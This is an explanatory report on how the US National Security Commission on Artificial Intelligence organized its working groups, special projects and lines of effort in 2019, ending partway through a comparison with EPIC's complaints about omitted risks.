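# How the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence organized its work: working groups and lines of effort

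## The mandate and the first division of work, August 2018 to July 2019

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary 15-member body that advised the US Congress and President on artificial intelligence (AI) from 2019 to 2021. Congress created it in section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, the annual defense policy law, which President Donald Trump signed on 13 August 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair.

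In 2019 the commissioners split their inquiry among small working groups, each of which studied one area and reported to the full commission. They later presented their advice under "lines of effort", a military planning term for sets of related actions toward one goal. Most of the evidence on how they organized themselves is in internal emails, slides and meeting summaries, many partly blacked out. The commission released these after the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, sued it.

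### Members and mandate

The key lawmaker behind the provision, according to the science policy news service of AIP, the American Institute of Physics, was Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who chaired a House Armed Services subcommittee. Congress kept most of the appointments for itself. On each of six committees the senior Republican and the senior Democrat named one commissioner apiece, which made twelve. The trade publication Inside Defense traced who chose whom:

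| Committee | Republican's choice | Democrat's choice |
|---|---|---|
| House Armed Services | Eric Schmidt | Eric Horvitz (Microsoft Research) |
| Senate Armed Services | Katharina McFarland (former Pentagon acquisition official) | Robert Work |
| House Energy and Commerce | Andy Jassy (Amazon Web Services) | Mignon Clyburn (former communications regulator) |
| Senate Commerce | José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University) | Ken Ford (Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition) |
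| House Intelligence | Safra Catz (Oracle) | Steve Chien (NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory) |
| Senate Intelligence | Jason Matheny (former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm) | Chris Darby (In-Q-Tel) |

The Defense Department appointed William Mark of the research institute SRI International and Andrew Moore of Google Cloud to two of the other three seats. The Commerce Department chose Gilman Louie, a venture investor who had founded In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed fund that Darby now ran. Darby was Senator Mark Warner's second choice. Warner had first picked a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, but withdrew the name when the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve. Catz and Jassy joined while their companies were fighting in court over a Pentagon cloud program.

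The act placed the commission in the executive branch, but Trump (2018) objected in *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* that a body with 12 of its 15 members chosen by legislators could not constitutionally belong there. He still welcomed the commission and said his administration would treat it as an independent entity.

Its general task was to consider the "methods and means necessary" to advance AI for the country's national security and defense needs. Under that heading Congress listed ten subjects, lettered A to J, which the commission copied into an early slide deck, NSCAI's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. In brief they were:

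- A: US competitiveness in AI, including public-private partnerships and investment
- B: ways to keep a technological advantage
- C: international cooperation and competition, including foreign investment
- D: ways to encourage basic and advanced research
- E: workforce and education incentives to attract talent
- F: the risks of military AI, American and foreign, including the law of armed conflict and the danger of escalation
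- G: the ethics of future uses in security and defense
- H: data standards and the sharing of training data
- I: the evolution of AI and mechanisms for managing it
- J: anything else relevant to the common defense

Nearly every item is limited to matters of national security or defense, but the first plan for dividing the work was less restrictive.

### A deadline before the first meeting

Congress wanted an initial report within 180 days, by 9 February 2019. On 22 February EPIC (2019) announced that it had filed a request for the overdue report, and complained that nobody had disclosed anything about the commission's plans, operations or findings. There was probably little to disclose, because the commissioners did not meet until 11 March, a month after the deadline, and most of the staff arrived in late April. Ylli Bajraktari, the executive director, attributed the delay in setting up the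 commission to that winter's government shutdown "and other factors".

The slide deck gives a different calendar, with an interim report due in May 2019, annual reports in August 2019 and August 2020, and a final report in October 2020. The May date may come from counting 180 days from 13 November 2018, the deadline for naming commissioners, rather than from the signing of the law, but this is a guess. The commission sent nothing to Congress in May either.

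### Five groups

The same deck contains a proposal for five working groups, with topics under each:

- **Maintaining global leadership in AI research:** advanced computing (with quantum science as the example), machine learning and algorithms, contextual AI, explainable AI, national programs, and federally funded research centers.
- **Maintaining global leadership in national security AI applications:** the AI strategies of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, cyber defense, space, attacks on social cohesion and on critical infrastructure, and faster adoption across the security agencies.
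- **Exploiting AI for the betterment of citizens and the economy:** adoption in energy, finance, transportation and agriculture, barriers to startups, corporate use, and privacy concerns.
- **Preparing citizens for an AI future:** changes to schooling that would spur science and engineering, national education programs, changes in human experience, automation and the future of work, trust, and ways to speed up "acceptance and excitement".
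- **Ensuring international competitiveness in AI:** export controls, immigration, treaties, arms control, international bodies, and "potential carrots and sticks".

The plan only partly matches the statutory list. Research corresponds to subject D, applications to B, the preparation of citizens to E and the international group to C. None of the five groups covers data standards (H), or ethics (G) unless one counts privacy and trust. The plan addresses the risks of military use (F) only through treaties and arms control. The third group also included farming and finance, which Congress had not mentioned.

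The commissioners adopted the five-part scheme at their first plenary, or full meeting, in Arlington, Virginia. Twelve attended, all but Catz, Horvitz and Jassy. They agreed to hold a plenary every other month and to set up five working groups that would meet monthly, according to the summary of conclusions filed with *Orientation* (2019), an email from Gable, the commission's chief of staff. Each group was to have three commissioners, two permanent staff members and an outside expert. The groups' titles had changed slightly, so that the fourth now covered "citizens and the workforce" and the fifth covered cooperation as well as competitiveness. Commissioners also asked for attention to China, to the links between AI and fields such as synthetic biology, to how AI might enhance fairness and justice, and to the challenge of making Americans "AI optimists".

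### The group that closed

The plan had changed six weeks later. *Status Update* (Bajraktari, 2019), the first of a series of emails to commissioners, reported on 24 April that the third group was now called "Public-Private Partnerships for the Prosperity and Security of our Citizens". Its members were Clyburn, Jassy and Chien. The group would meet in Silicon Valley on 7 May and brief the plenary on 20 May. It would shut down "after this meeting", and the staff would continue the topic as a special project. The phrase most naturally refers to the plenary, but by 13 May, a week before the plenary, Bajraktari was writing that the group "has now been disbanded".

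His membership lists show how little the closure disturbed:

| Group in the March plan | Members on 24 April | Status after 20 May |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Moore, Schmidt, Horvitz | Group 1 |
| National security applications | Catz, Ford, McFarland, Jassy, Chien | Group 2 |
| Citizens and the economy | Clyburn, Jassy, Chien | Special project on partnerships |
| Preparing citizens | Griffiths, Work, Mark, Clyburn | Group 3 |
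| International competitiveness | Matheny, Darby, Louie | Group 4 |

By late April, Clyburn, Jassy and Chien each had seats in two groups, although the 15 commissioners could have been divided into five groups of three. Without the third group, on partnerships, every commissioner belonged to exactly one group. It looks as though somebody had already divided the commission into four groups and kept the partnerships group as an addition for a single meeting.

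Bajraktari gave no reason for the change in his emails. The most likely reason is that the benefit of AI to the civilian economy was hard to fit under the mandate's list of subjects, which was so tied to defense. The description of the special project supports this reading. The project was to concentrate on public-private partnerships, which appear in the statute under subject A, and on cooperation between the Defense Department and the "National Security Innovation Base", the companies and laboratories on which defense technology depends. The description does not mention privacy or the four civilian sectors on the original slide.

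By 28 May Bajraktari had renumbered the groups to close the gap. In papers from early May, "Working Group 4" therefore means the group on preparing citizens, while in papers from June it means the international group. It is safer to identify the groups by subject, as the research, applications, workforce and international groups.

### The decisions of 20 May

At the second plenary, in Cupertino, California, the commissioners made the new structure official. NSCAI's *Plenary Session #2, May 20, 2019 Summary of Discussion and Conclusions* (2019) lists four working groups and three special projects, which individual commissioners would volunteer to support. The projects covered public-private partnerships, the responsible use of AI (including ethics), and data to support AI. The five-group plan had not assigned ethics or data to any group. Both now became subjects of staff-run studies without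 assigned commissioners. The applications group took on lethal autonomous weapons.

A framework for the data project shows how such a study was meant to cut across the groups, with one strand for each: data for research, operational use, workforce training, and sharing among allies. The commission's chief technology adviser, who had come from the government's standards institute, was to lead the project, and the staff planned a workshop for September.

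Of the other two projects, the one on partnerships moved faster. It had inherited a topic and a first round of discussion, and it held a series of sessions at a Navy warfare center in Indiana on 8 July. For the ethics project, the staff enlisted two outside ethicists, from Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon, and aimed to hold a first briefing in July. By 23 July, Bajraktari had announced that the ethics project would first meet in September.

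The commissioners also settled a timetable, with three phases of work:

1. Assessment, to identify the hard questions.
2. Analysis, to develop early recommendations.
3. Findings, to refine the recommendations and build coalitions behind them.

The commission planned a preliminary report in July 2019, an interim report in November 2019 and a final report in March 2021. The interim report was to assess the current competition and convey the commission's main public messages. It would also include any recommendations ready by November, in time to influence the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. Beyond these three, the final report lists a second interim report, in October 2020, and two quarterly memorandums.

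The commission's mandate ran to October 2020, so it needed an extension from Congress to continue until March 2021. In April, Schmidt and Work had authorized Bajraktari, at his request, to ask the congressional committees for five more months. He thought the late start warranted this, and he still had to find out which commissioners would stay on. Congress had not granted the extension by 20 May, when the commission was already planning around it. By mid-June, the U.S. House of Representatives' draft of the next defense act, *H.R. 2500* (2019), had a section on extending the commission. Congress granted the extension in section 1735 of the final act, which amended section 1051, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2020).

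### The initial report

Outsiders could see very little of this. After the third plenary, on 11 July, the defense trade outlet C4ISRNET complained that the commission's press release gave no specifics of its reports, assessments or briefings. The first fuller account was the initial report to Congress. In its July draft, NSCAI (2019) wrongly told Congress that the commissioners had decided at their first meeting to organize themselves into four working groups.

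The March summary gives five working groups, as do Bajraktari's emails of April and early May, while the draft gives four. The earlier papers deserve more trust because they were written during the events, whereas the draft looks back from July. The draft may describe the structure that existed when it was written and attach it to the meeting where the idea of working groups began. Few readers could have noticed, because the press release on the March meeting, in the passage that Inside Defense quoted, mentioned "subordinate working groups" without a number. The published version also gave four, judging by Brody's summary for the trade site ExecutiveGov.

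The draft's count of working group meetings still seems to reflect the fifth group. The draft counts nine meetings up to 11 July, but the group sessions that Bajraktari's emails report or schedule total nine only if they include the Silicon Valley meeting of 7 May.

The draft's descriptions of the four groups also differ from the slides. The research group was to find policy reforms, incentives or appropriations that would speed up academic research and commercial innovation. The applications group would look for ways to adopt AI "at speed and scale", and the international group would consider competitiveness, alliances and norms. The workforce group kept its old title, "Preparing Our Citizens for an AI Future", but its task was now to build an AI-ready national security workforce. Its description no longer included schooling for the general public, the future of work or public trust, which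 were all on the original slide. This was the second reduction in the civilian side of the plan, this time without closing a group.

The commission sent the report to Congress on 31 July 2019, almost six months late. The next report, due in August, was also late, as the court noted in EPIC's lawsuit, *Elec. Privacy Info. Ctr. v. Nat'l Sec. Comm'n on Artificial Intelligence*. EPIC's *U.S. AI Commission Releases Initial Report, Priorities Ignored, Secret Meetings Continue* objected that the report left out the risks Congress had told the commission to study. Work told reporters on a call that "there's not a lot of substance in the report" and that the commission was still listening and finding facts, according to C4ISRNET's *National Security Commission will offer big AI report in 2021* (2019). The article took the most concrete conclusion to be that the future of AI would be a question for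 the 117th Congress, which would not sit until January 2021.

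## Who led the working groups and how they operated in 2019

A commissioner chaired each of the four working groups that remained after May 2019. C4ISRNET (2019) listed the chairs, after the initial report went to Congress, as Andrew Moore for research, Safra Catz for national security applications, José-Marie Griffiths for the workforce, and Jason Matheny for international questions.

### The chairs and their groups

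Moore ran artificial intelligence at Google Cloud. He had taught computer science and robotics at Carnegie Mellon University until 2006, left to open Google's engineering office in Pittsburgh, and returned as dean from 2014 to 2018, according to biographies released by NSCAI (2020). The other members of his research group were Schmidt and Horvitz. Their objective, according to NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research* (2019), was to identify "concrete steps" the country could take to keep its lead in AI research and development, especially in work that strengthened security and defense. They were to examine research priorities, infrastructure, funding, policy and "application accelerants", which presumably meant ways of moving research into use.

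Catz had worked at an investment bank until 1999, had sat on Oracle's board since 2001, and ran the company's global operations as co-chief executive. The other members of her group were Ford, McFarland, Jassy and Chien. The group's objective was nearly the same as the research group's, with "application" in place of research and development. It was to study how the security agencies organized, governed and acquired AI, and what money and resources AI required. McFarland, who had headed acquisition for the Army, seems to have acted as an informal deputy, since the staff sent drafts and proposed talking points to her and Catz together.

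Griffiths, the president of Dakota State University, had a physics degree, a doctorate in information science and more than 30 years of experience in higher education. Work, Mark and Clyburn were the other members of the workforce group. The group was to determine the current state of the AI workforce and recommend how the country could build and keep one that met its security needs.

Matheny had directed the intelligence agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), and before that had studied existential risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He also co-chaired the task force that wrote the White House's AI research plan of October 2016. By 2019 he headed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new research center at Georgetown University. Darby and Louie were the other members of his international group. According to a meeting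 summary that NSCAI (2020) released, the group's objective was to identify "non-military steps" that would keep the United States from losing its advantage to adversaries, and to find common interests on which the country could lead international cooperation. Its topics included technology transfer, technical standards and immigration.

None of the four objectives mentions ethics or the risks of military AI. Immigration, however, was on two groups' agendas, because the workforce group also planned to address it in the autumn.

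### Members, guests and stand-ins

Membership of these four groups did not change between late April and September, but attendance varied. All three members of the international group attended its first meeting on 7 May. All three members of the research group took part on 28 June, though the agenda listed Horvitz as joining remotely.

The applications group is harder to reconstruct. A staff member's email thanking people for taking part in its first meeting, on 26 April, went to recipients including Matheny and Work, who belonged to other groups. They may have attended as guests, or they may not have attended at all, since Catz replied by inviting comments from "any of the commissioners who weren't there". The exchange is in Catz and Gable's *AI Commission* (2020), a file of Catz's emails.

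Jassy sometimes sent a substitute. The agenda for the partnerships meeting of 7 May lists someone attending on his behalf. In late May his office asked Catz to move the next applications meeting and offered three other dates. She called the first two a "non-starter" and was busy on the third, so the meeting stayed on 11 June and Jassy missed it. On 9 September he joined by secure video, and a representative also attended. The commission blacked out the representative's name because the name did not add to public understanding of the government's activities, according to NSCAI's *Vaughn Index*, which lists the legal grounds for each redaction. It also blacked out most staff names, so it is impossible to tell who drafted what.

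On 9 September the applications and workforce groups met at the same time. Work had what he called a "reassigned role" with the workforce group, but he had promised to brief the applications group on the Third Offset Strategy, the Pentagon effort he had helped lead to regain a military edge over rivals. Three days before the meetings, he asked both chairs whether he could stay with the applications group all day to hear what the armed services were doing. Catz wrote that she would be "thrilled, obviously". The workforce agenda still listed him as an attendee. Neither group's summary lists him among the commissioners present, although he was the first speaker on the applications agenda. The applications summary also doesn't list Ford, a full member of that group.

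### Support for the special projects

On 17 June Bajraktari reported that Griffiths and Matheny, who were both already running a working group, were supporting the special project on ethics and responsible use. His update is in the same file as NSCAI's *US vs China in AI Research* (2020). In his updates, Bajraktari named no commissioner for the partnerships and data projects. Clyburn, who had chaired the short-lived partnerships group, may have stayed involved, but he did not mention her in that role.

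By mid-June, the ethics staff had talked to the Defense Innovation Board (a Pentagon advisory panel that Schmidt also chaired), the OECD and the RAND Corporation about AI principles, to psychologists and think tanks about bias, and to Pentagon officials about reviews of autonomous weapons. But the ethics project's first meeting slipped from September to 10 October. The applications group's staff had by then promised to share a draft of the interim report by 27 September, so anything that came out of the ethics meeting would have to be added to a text that commissioners were already reading. This fits poorly with the July draft of the initial report, in which NSCAI called itself "firmly committed" to building ethics into all of its analysis.

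### From briefings to report text

The same draft told Congress that each working group met monthly. The groups actually met less often, judging by the dates in the updates to commissioners from Bajraktari (2019), in *NSCAI*, and in the meeting papers:

| Group | First meeting | Second meeting | Third meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 8 May (by video) | 28 June | 26 September (planned) |
| Applications | 26 April | 11 June | 9 September |
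| Workforce | 17 May | 7 June | 9 September |
| International | 7 May | 20 June | 16 September (planned) |

No working group met in July or August. Staff did the work between meetings. Their number grew from nine in late April to about 20 in July and 29 by early September, including 11 on loan from government departments. They worked in three teams: research and analysis, outreach, and operations. Fifteen outside experts were also on call. Between March and July, commissioners and staff received more than 100 briefings, some classified.

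The four-hour research meeting at the Pentagon on 28 June followed the usual procedure. The staff had compared six published studies of American and Chinese AI research, apparently for this meeting. Officials from the White House science office, the Defense and Energy departments, the intelligence agencies and the National Science Foundation then described their spending on AI research and how they chose what to fund. The commissioners kept the last hour and three-quarters for an "executive session" on research priorities, funding options and what to take to the July plenary.

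Afterwards the staff wrote a "summary of conclusions", which listed under separate headings what the commissioners had discussed, what they had agreed and what the staff would do next. One of the staff's tasks was to collect success stories about federally funded basic research for the commission's reports. The group had evidently settled on part of its argument and now wanted examples. The commission blacked out much of what the members agreed, partly because some of the ideas never reached a full report. It also withheld 24 other records in full, totaling 232 pages, from its April 2020 release (NSCAI, 2020).

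Chairs could influence whom their groups heard. A discussion paper for the first workforce meeting required Griffiths to approve every expert in advance. In July, Catz told Bajraktari that a speaker from the Office of Commercial and Economic Analysis, a Defense Department unit, had been too rushed, and asked for a deeper discussion at her group's next meeting. The office had 75 minutes on 9 September, more time than any other presenter that day. Mostly, though, Catz approved material that the staff had drafted. They wrote her talking points for the May plenary ("Looks good", she replied) and a thank-you letter for her to sign.

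After the July plenary, the staff began to write the interim report. Schmidt had asked for a shared document on what the group "currently believes to be true", so the staff listed "framework beliefs", stated without evidence, on which commissioners could comment until 1 September. Catz sent edits, mostly to the order, and added "Feel free to ignore". The staff of each working group also prepared a research memo on what the group had learned so far, and Bajraktari expected these memos to supply the "meat" of the report.

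The two meetings of 9 September were meant to turn these memos into agreed text. Each group heard speakers until 2:30 p.m. and then had two and a half hours for its own discussion. Under its agenda, the workforce group was to agree on the memo's assessments and a draft list of recommendations. The staff were then to revise the memo and mark the points on which commissioners agreed. The applications group also told its staff to work with "the writing team" to move its memo into the interim report. Commissioners would see a draft by 27 September and comment on a call the following week. McFarland was to help the staff identify the main recommendations on acquisition.

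The workforce group also had a longer schedule, a "campaign plan" in NSCAI's *Working Group 3* (2020):

| Quarter | Planned work |
|---|---|
| April–June 2019 | Assess current practices, map stakeholders, identify "champions" |
| July–September 2019 | Gather stakeholders' views, create interim recommendations |
| October–December 2019 | Gather more views, draft recommendations, shift research from the government workforce to the general one |
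| January–March 2020 | Build the draft recommendations, plan how to phase them in, estimate costs, seek feedback |
| April–June 2020 | Revise, and continue research on the general workforce |
| July–September 2020 | Complete the recommendations and their costs |
| October–December 2020 | Activate the champions, support articles, run an awareness campaign |

The group planned to look for champions before it had any recommendations, and it reserved the whole last quarter for winning support. The July draft omitted the general workforce, but the schedule included it for late 2019, so the group had postponed at least part of its civilian subject rather than dropped it. On 9 September its members agreed to begin shifting toward immigration and education from primary school to graduate study.

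### Vendors as advisers

Five of the 15 commissioners had ties to large technology firms. Catz, Jassy, Horvitz and Moore worked for such firms, and Schmidt was a technical adviser to Google's parent company. EPIC's objection that representatives of these firms "dominate" the commission is exaggerated as a matter of numbers, but the working groups concentrated them. Every member of the research group was one of the five. Catz chaired the applications group, which studied how the government should buy AI, and Jassy was a member. The other two groups had none of the five.

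Reporters asked Work about people with a stake in government contracts advising Congress. He replied that the process had so far been self-policing, with commissioners declaring their companies' interests when relevant, C4ISRNET reported. He said he and Schmidt were also trying to reach consensus on every recommendation, "preferably unanimous", so that "one person isn't able to tilt the playing field".

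Commissioners made the disclosures Work described to one another in closed meetings, where outsiders could not check them. EPIC learned from records released in November 2020 that Schmidt had also filed a 38-page ethics disclosure form. Filing a form does not exclude a commissioner from discussions, however, and the article includes nothing from Work about commissioners recusing themselves. The applications group's summary for 9 September, which is complete except for one name, records no disclosure or recusal, although Catz and Jassy took part and the group called for a new approach to acquisition. The summary is only two pages long and might have left such things out.

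Consensus is the stronger of the two safeguards, but only against favoritism toward a single company. Oracle and Amazon were at odds in court, so Catz and Jassy each had reason to object to advice that favored the other's firm. But both companies stood to gain if the government bought more AI and bought it faster, so one would expect Catz and Jassy to agree on advice to do so, whether or not it was sound. A preference for unanimity also makes it easier for one commissioner to hold up a recommendation that would hurt his or her employer. Consensus applies to the recommendations, and by that stage the chairs and staff have already chosen the questions and the speakers.

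None of this proves that the advice was bad. The people who appointed these commissioners knew where they worked and presumably wanted their experience. In her released emails from April to September 2019, Catz approves drafts, arranges meetings and passes on articles about China, but does not argue for Oracle. The acquisition recommendations went to McFarland, who by then worked for a consulting firm but did not run a vendor. Still, Work did not explain in his reply why the head of a vendor chaired the study of government purchasing when a former head of Army acquisition was in the same group.

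## The five lines of effort and the place of ethics, November 2019

The commission submitted its interim report to Congress on 4 November 2019, judging by *Artificial Intel* (2019), a commentary from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The commissioners arranged their advice in NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) under five lines of effort, each with a set of "initial consensus judgments". They said they could not yet make final recommendations or rank investments with dollar figures attached.

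They also set out seven general principles, one of which was that global leadership in AI is a national security priority. These probably grew out of the "framework beliefs" that commissioners had commented on over the summer. Bajraktari had told them in August that their comments would help the staff develop the list into a framework for the November report.

### From four groups to five lines

| Line of effort | Judgments | Working group |
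|---|---|---|
| Invest in AI research and development | 5 | Research |
| Apply AI to national security missions | 7 | Applications |
| Train and recruit AI talent | 7 | Workforce |
| Protect and build upon US technology advantages | 4 | International (inferred) |
| Marshal global AI cooperation | 4 | International (inferred) |

The counts follow NSCAI's *Solicitation of Written Comments by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which numbers these judgments from 1 to 27. A reader of the interim report could count only 25, because the talent line has five judgments followed by "two realities" about the American talent pool. The commission later counted the two realities as judgments 18 and 19, and gave the same total in its *First Quarter Recommendations*.

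The first three lines clearly continue the work of three groups, since they reuse wording and material from those groups' meetings. The other two appear to come from the international group, but this is an inference. By July that group's title was "International Cooperation and Competitiveness in AI", and the protection line deals with competitiveness while the cooperation line deals with cooperation. The original plan for the group had listed export controls, which ended up under protection, and arms control, which ended up under cooperation. Bajraktari also reported that the group's June meeting was about allies and partners and had produced some early ideas for the special project on data. The first judgment under cooperation calls for a network of partners that would share data. The subject of the group's September meeting might have settled the question, but it is blacked out in his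 updates.

The fit is not perfect. The group's objective was to find "non-military steps", yet one of the cooperation judgments is about whether allied armed forces will be able to operate together. Immigration was on the group's agenda but went to the talent line of effort.

The commissioners did not explain the split. They may have made it because they had designed the groups around subjects to study, whereas the chapter on the five lines describes work for the US government to do. Protection would fall mostly to the Commerce and Treasury departments and law enforcement, and cooperation to diplomats and the armed forces.

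The special projects on partnerships and data did not get their own lines of effort, but the report touches on both. Under the research line, it describes the Navy warfare center in Indiana, which the partnerships project visited in July, as a promising model for regional technology hubs. Much of a judgment on Pentagon infrastructure concerns data management.

### Research and the $165 million

In the line of effort on research, the commissioners argued that federal funding had not kept pace with AI's potential or with competitors' spending. Their best evidence is about the National Science Foundation (NSF), which manages 85 percent of federal funding for academic computer science.

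The research group heard at the Pentagon on 28 June that the foundation had funded $165 million of AI proposals in 2018 and left $190 million of highly rated ones unfunded, according to NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research Summary of Conclusions* (2019). Funding them all would have taken $355 million, or 2.15 times what the foundation spent. In the interim report the unfunded amount is $185 million, which lowers the total to $350 million and the ratio to 2.12. The commission did not explain the change, but either figure supports its claim that the foundation's budget for basic AI research "would need to double" to cover the best proposals.

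The same note in the report lists $122 million funded and $174 million unfunded for 2017. The foundation would have needed 2.4 times its budget that year to cover both. Between the two years, funding rose by 35 percent and the unfunded amount by only 6 percent, so the shortfall was large but shrinking relative to the budget. The commissioners did not mention this. The figures came from a presentation by the foundation, which had an interest in showing how much more money it could use.

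At most, this sum justifies doubling one agency's AI budget. In its first judgment, NSCAI went much further and called for investments "multiple times greater than current levels". To support this, it pointed out that requested funding for core AI research outside defense had grown by less than 2 percent for fiscal year 2020. But it conceded in its notes that no definitive figures existed for earlier years, and that estimates of China's public spending on AI research ran from a few billion dollars to tens of billions. NSCAI made a good case for more money, but its call for several times more depends on a comparison that it could not make precisely.

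The other four research judgments are about how to spend the money. The commissioners wanted regional clusters of AI research, more flexible grants, and a list of priorities specific to national security, such as algorithms that can learn from little data or withstand attack. They also objected to the legal caps on funding and staff at research centers that work for the Defense Department.

Other material from the June meeting reached the report. The group had agreed that the American advantage in AI research was "at risk sooner than appreciated", and the report contains almost the same phrase. The staff had been assigned to collect success stories, which seems to have led to a passage crediting government research with stealth aircraft, GPS, the internet and advanced microchips. In the index to its February 2020 release of records, NSCAI (2020) confirmed that a 54-page draft of the group's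 research memo had informed the interim report, but it withheld the entire draft, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

### Applications and "critical mass"

The applications line is about why defense and intelligence agencies had published plans for AI but were not using it widely. The commissioners blamed slow approvals, unsuitable purchasing rules and poor infrastructure. They illustrated the delays with an example drawn from conversations with officials, not a measured case. An application that takes two weeks to develop might then need more than six months of approvals to share the data, another six months to a year of approvals to run on an existing network, and several more months to receive software updates. If this is at all typical, better algorithms would do little to speed up deployment.

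Much of this line came from the group's meeting on 9 September. In its two-page summary of the meeting, NSCAI recorded the view that small, successful programs "are not creating a critical mass for organizational change". The same words appear in the interim report, under a judgment that isolated programs need leadership from the top. The complaint about a "peacetime mentality" in acquisition also appears in both texts. At least five of the seven judgments have a counterpart in the summary.

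One finding changed between September and the report. In September, the group called trustworthy and reliable AI "an operational necessity". The report instead describes rapidly fielding AI as the necessity, and investment in reliability as a means to that end. The group had also proposed that agencies adopt a system once it could respond faster than a human and as accurately, provided it was reliable and safe enough. The report's judgment omits this minimum threshold and warns against letting technical hurdles become excuses for inaction. The threshold was fairly permissive, so the commissioners may have dropped it out of caution. But without it, the judgment does not specify how reliable a system must be before an agency uses it.

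The remaining two judgments have no clear counterpart in the September summary. One is that the government should invest heavily in computing infrastructure, including the cloud. The other is that agencies should use more off-the-shelf commercial AI for tasks such as personnel and logistics. Both would benefit companies like Oracle and Amazon, but the advice may still have been sound. The commission said much of the government's data was unlabeled, scattered across separate networks or inaccessible because of contracting rules.

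### Talent and the job framework

The commissioners found a severe shortage of AI knowledge in the Defense Department and elsewhere in the government. They blamed management more than the law, since agencies already had nearly all the hiring powers they needed but often failed to use them. This assessment relied heavily on more than 50 interviews between May and August 2019. NSCAI said reliable numbers were hard to get because job titles do not show who works on AI.

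The firmer evidence is about universities, where the number of computer science majors was growing ten times as fast as the number of tenure-track faculty. To support its judgment that the country depends on foreign talent, the commission cited a finding that most workers in AI-related jobs were not originally from the United States. The study came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny ran, so it was not entirely independent evidence.

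The "two realities" concern universities and foreign talent. The workforce group had agreed to begin shifting toward education and immigration only on 9 September, less than two months before the report went to Congress. This may be why the commissioners gave these two points a different label and promised further study of both.

The clearest product of the workforce group is the job framework in Appendix 3. In July the staff were already drafting it with the Defense Innovation Board and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a Pentagon office set up in 2018 to speed up the use of AI. At the September meeting the commissioners discussed how the three bodies could agree on a common version, and the staff took on the task of adding examples of job titles. The published model has seven types of worker:

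- **AI experts**, with experience equivalent to a PhD, who lead design and oversee testing
- **AI developers**, who prepare data and train models
- **Deployment specialists**, who install and maintain systems, much as mechanics and IT technicians do
- **End users**, such as F-35 pilots and intelligence analysts
- **Non-technical tactical leaders**, such as battalion commanders
- **Non-technical strategic leaders**, such as senior Pentagon officials
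- **Support roles**, including lawyers, recruiters and contracting officers

The model lists what each type of person produces and needs to know. The columns on training and numbers consist mostly of questions, such as how many AI experts the national security workforce needs. The commission said the two partner organizations had collaborated on the model but not on the rest of the report.

In September the group's members agreed that the government should establish hubs of data science and AI expertise to spread methods and manage talent, but none of the seven talent judgments includes this proposal.

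### Protection and cooperation

AI software is hard to protect because researchers publish openly and much of the code is public. In the protection line of effort, the commissioners therefore concentrated on hardware. About 90 percent of the industry that makes semiconductor manufacturing equipment was in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The three countries could preserve their lead in advanced chips if they restricted exports together, but if the United States acted alone, it would hurt its own companies and hardly affect its rivals' ability to buy the equipment.

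The commissioners were less sure about everything else. They thought controls on specific items would work poorly for a technology with so many uses, and preferred closer scrutiny of who would use a product and for what. They also wanted the government to keep trusted access to the latest chips, and asked law enforcement and universities to agree on ways to reduce foreign espionage without closing off research.

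The cooperation line has the least quantitative support. NSCAI argued mainly that the United States and its allies could pool data, research money and computing resources, and that their armed forces might otherwise end up with incompatible systems. It relied mostly on what allied officials had told it. Their testimony is good evidence that allies were worried but weaker evidence that pooling would work, particularly since the commission acknowledged that European privacy rules were a significant hurdle.

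The cooperation line also contains the most direct advice on the dangers of military AI. The commissioners were open to talks with China and Russia on AI safety and on strategic stability, meaning the conditions that keep nuclear powers from attacking one another. They were considering whether the United States should seek agreements banning the use of AI to authorize a nuclear launch. They doubted anyone could verify such a ban by technical means, but thought a shared norm might still be worth exploring.

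### A chapter without a number

Ethics has its own chapter after the five lines. The commissioners said they did not make it a line because it "cuts across" all five and matters in research, application, training, protection and cooperation. Timing was probably another reason, because the staff-run ethics project had planned its first meeting for less than four weeks before the report went to Congress. The commission had made ethics a sixth line by May 2020.

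The chapter divides ethical AI for national security into three components:

1. **Ethical design and development of trustworthy systems.** This depends on reliability, robustness, fairness, and whether people can audit a system and explain its results.
2. **Ethical use.** This concerns the circumstances in which it is appropriate to deploy AI at all.
3. **Preservation of rights and liberties.** Systems must respect legal rights throughout their life cycles, and abroad this includes American commitments on human rights and humanitarian law.

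NSCAI found broad agreement on much of the first component and less on the other two. It named armed conflict and domestic surveillance as areas of dispute and promised to take a clear position later. The chapter has no consensus judgments and is two pages long, compared with 24 for the lines of effort.

Only one of the 27 judgments mentions ethics by name, though ethics was supposed to cut across the lines of effort. It is the judgment that an AI-ready workforce needs training in ethical and responsible development. The judgments on military and intelligence applications cover reliability, which belongs to the first component, but not when it is right to use a system. In May the applications group had taken on lethal autonomous weapons, the subject where that question is hardest to avoid. The report has a short paragraph on them, in which the commissioners said they wanted to hear different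 sides before attempting a judgment.

When the commissioners discussed ethics at more length, they used it partly to argue for speed. Under the principle that ethics and strategic necessity are compatible, they worried that debate would "paralyze AI development" and wrote that there was an ethical imperative to field safe systems faster. Such systems might reduce civilian casualties, so delay could lead to more deaths. But this argument applies only to systems that have demonstrated this benefit, and the commissioners did not identify any.

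### The complaint about omitted risks

On 1 August 2019, EPIC objected that the initial report, released the day before, did not mention the risks of AI, international humanitarian law or "escalation dynamics", although Congress had told the commission to address them. EPIC also found no discussion of privacy and civil liberties, which it said an executive order on AI required.

The July draft of that report supports the complaint. It has two sentences on ethics and nothing on the subjects EPIC listed. According to C4ISRNET, Work told reporters that the commissioners had chosen not to give early recommendations because they did not want to have to change them as the technology changed. That explains the lack of recommendations, but the commission could still have named the risks.

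The interim report did better:

| Subject EPIC found missing | What the interim report added | What it still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI | A list of eight threats, from disinformation to accidents | Much on the risks of America's own military use |
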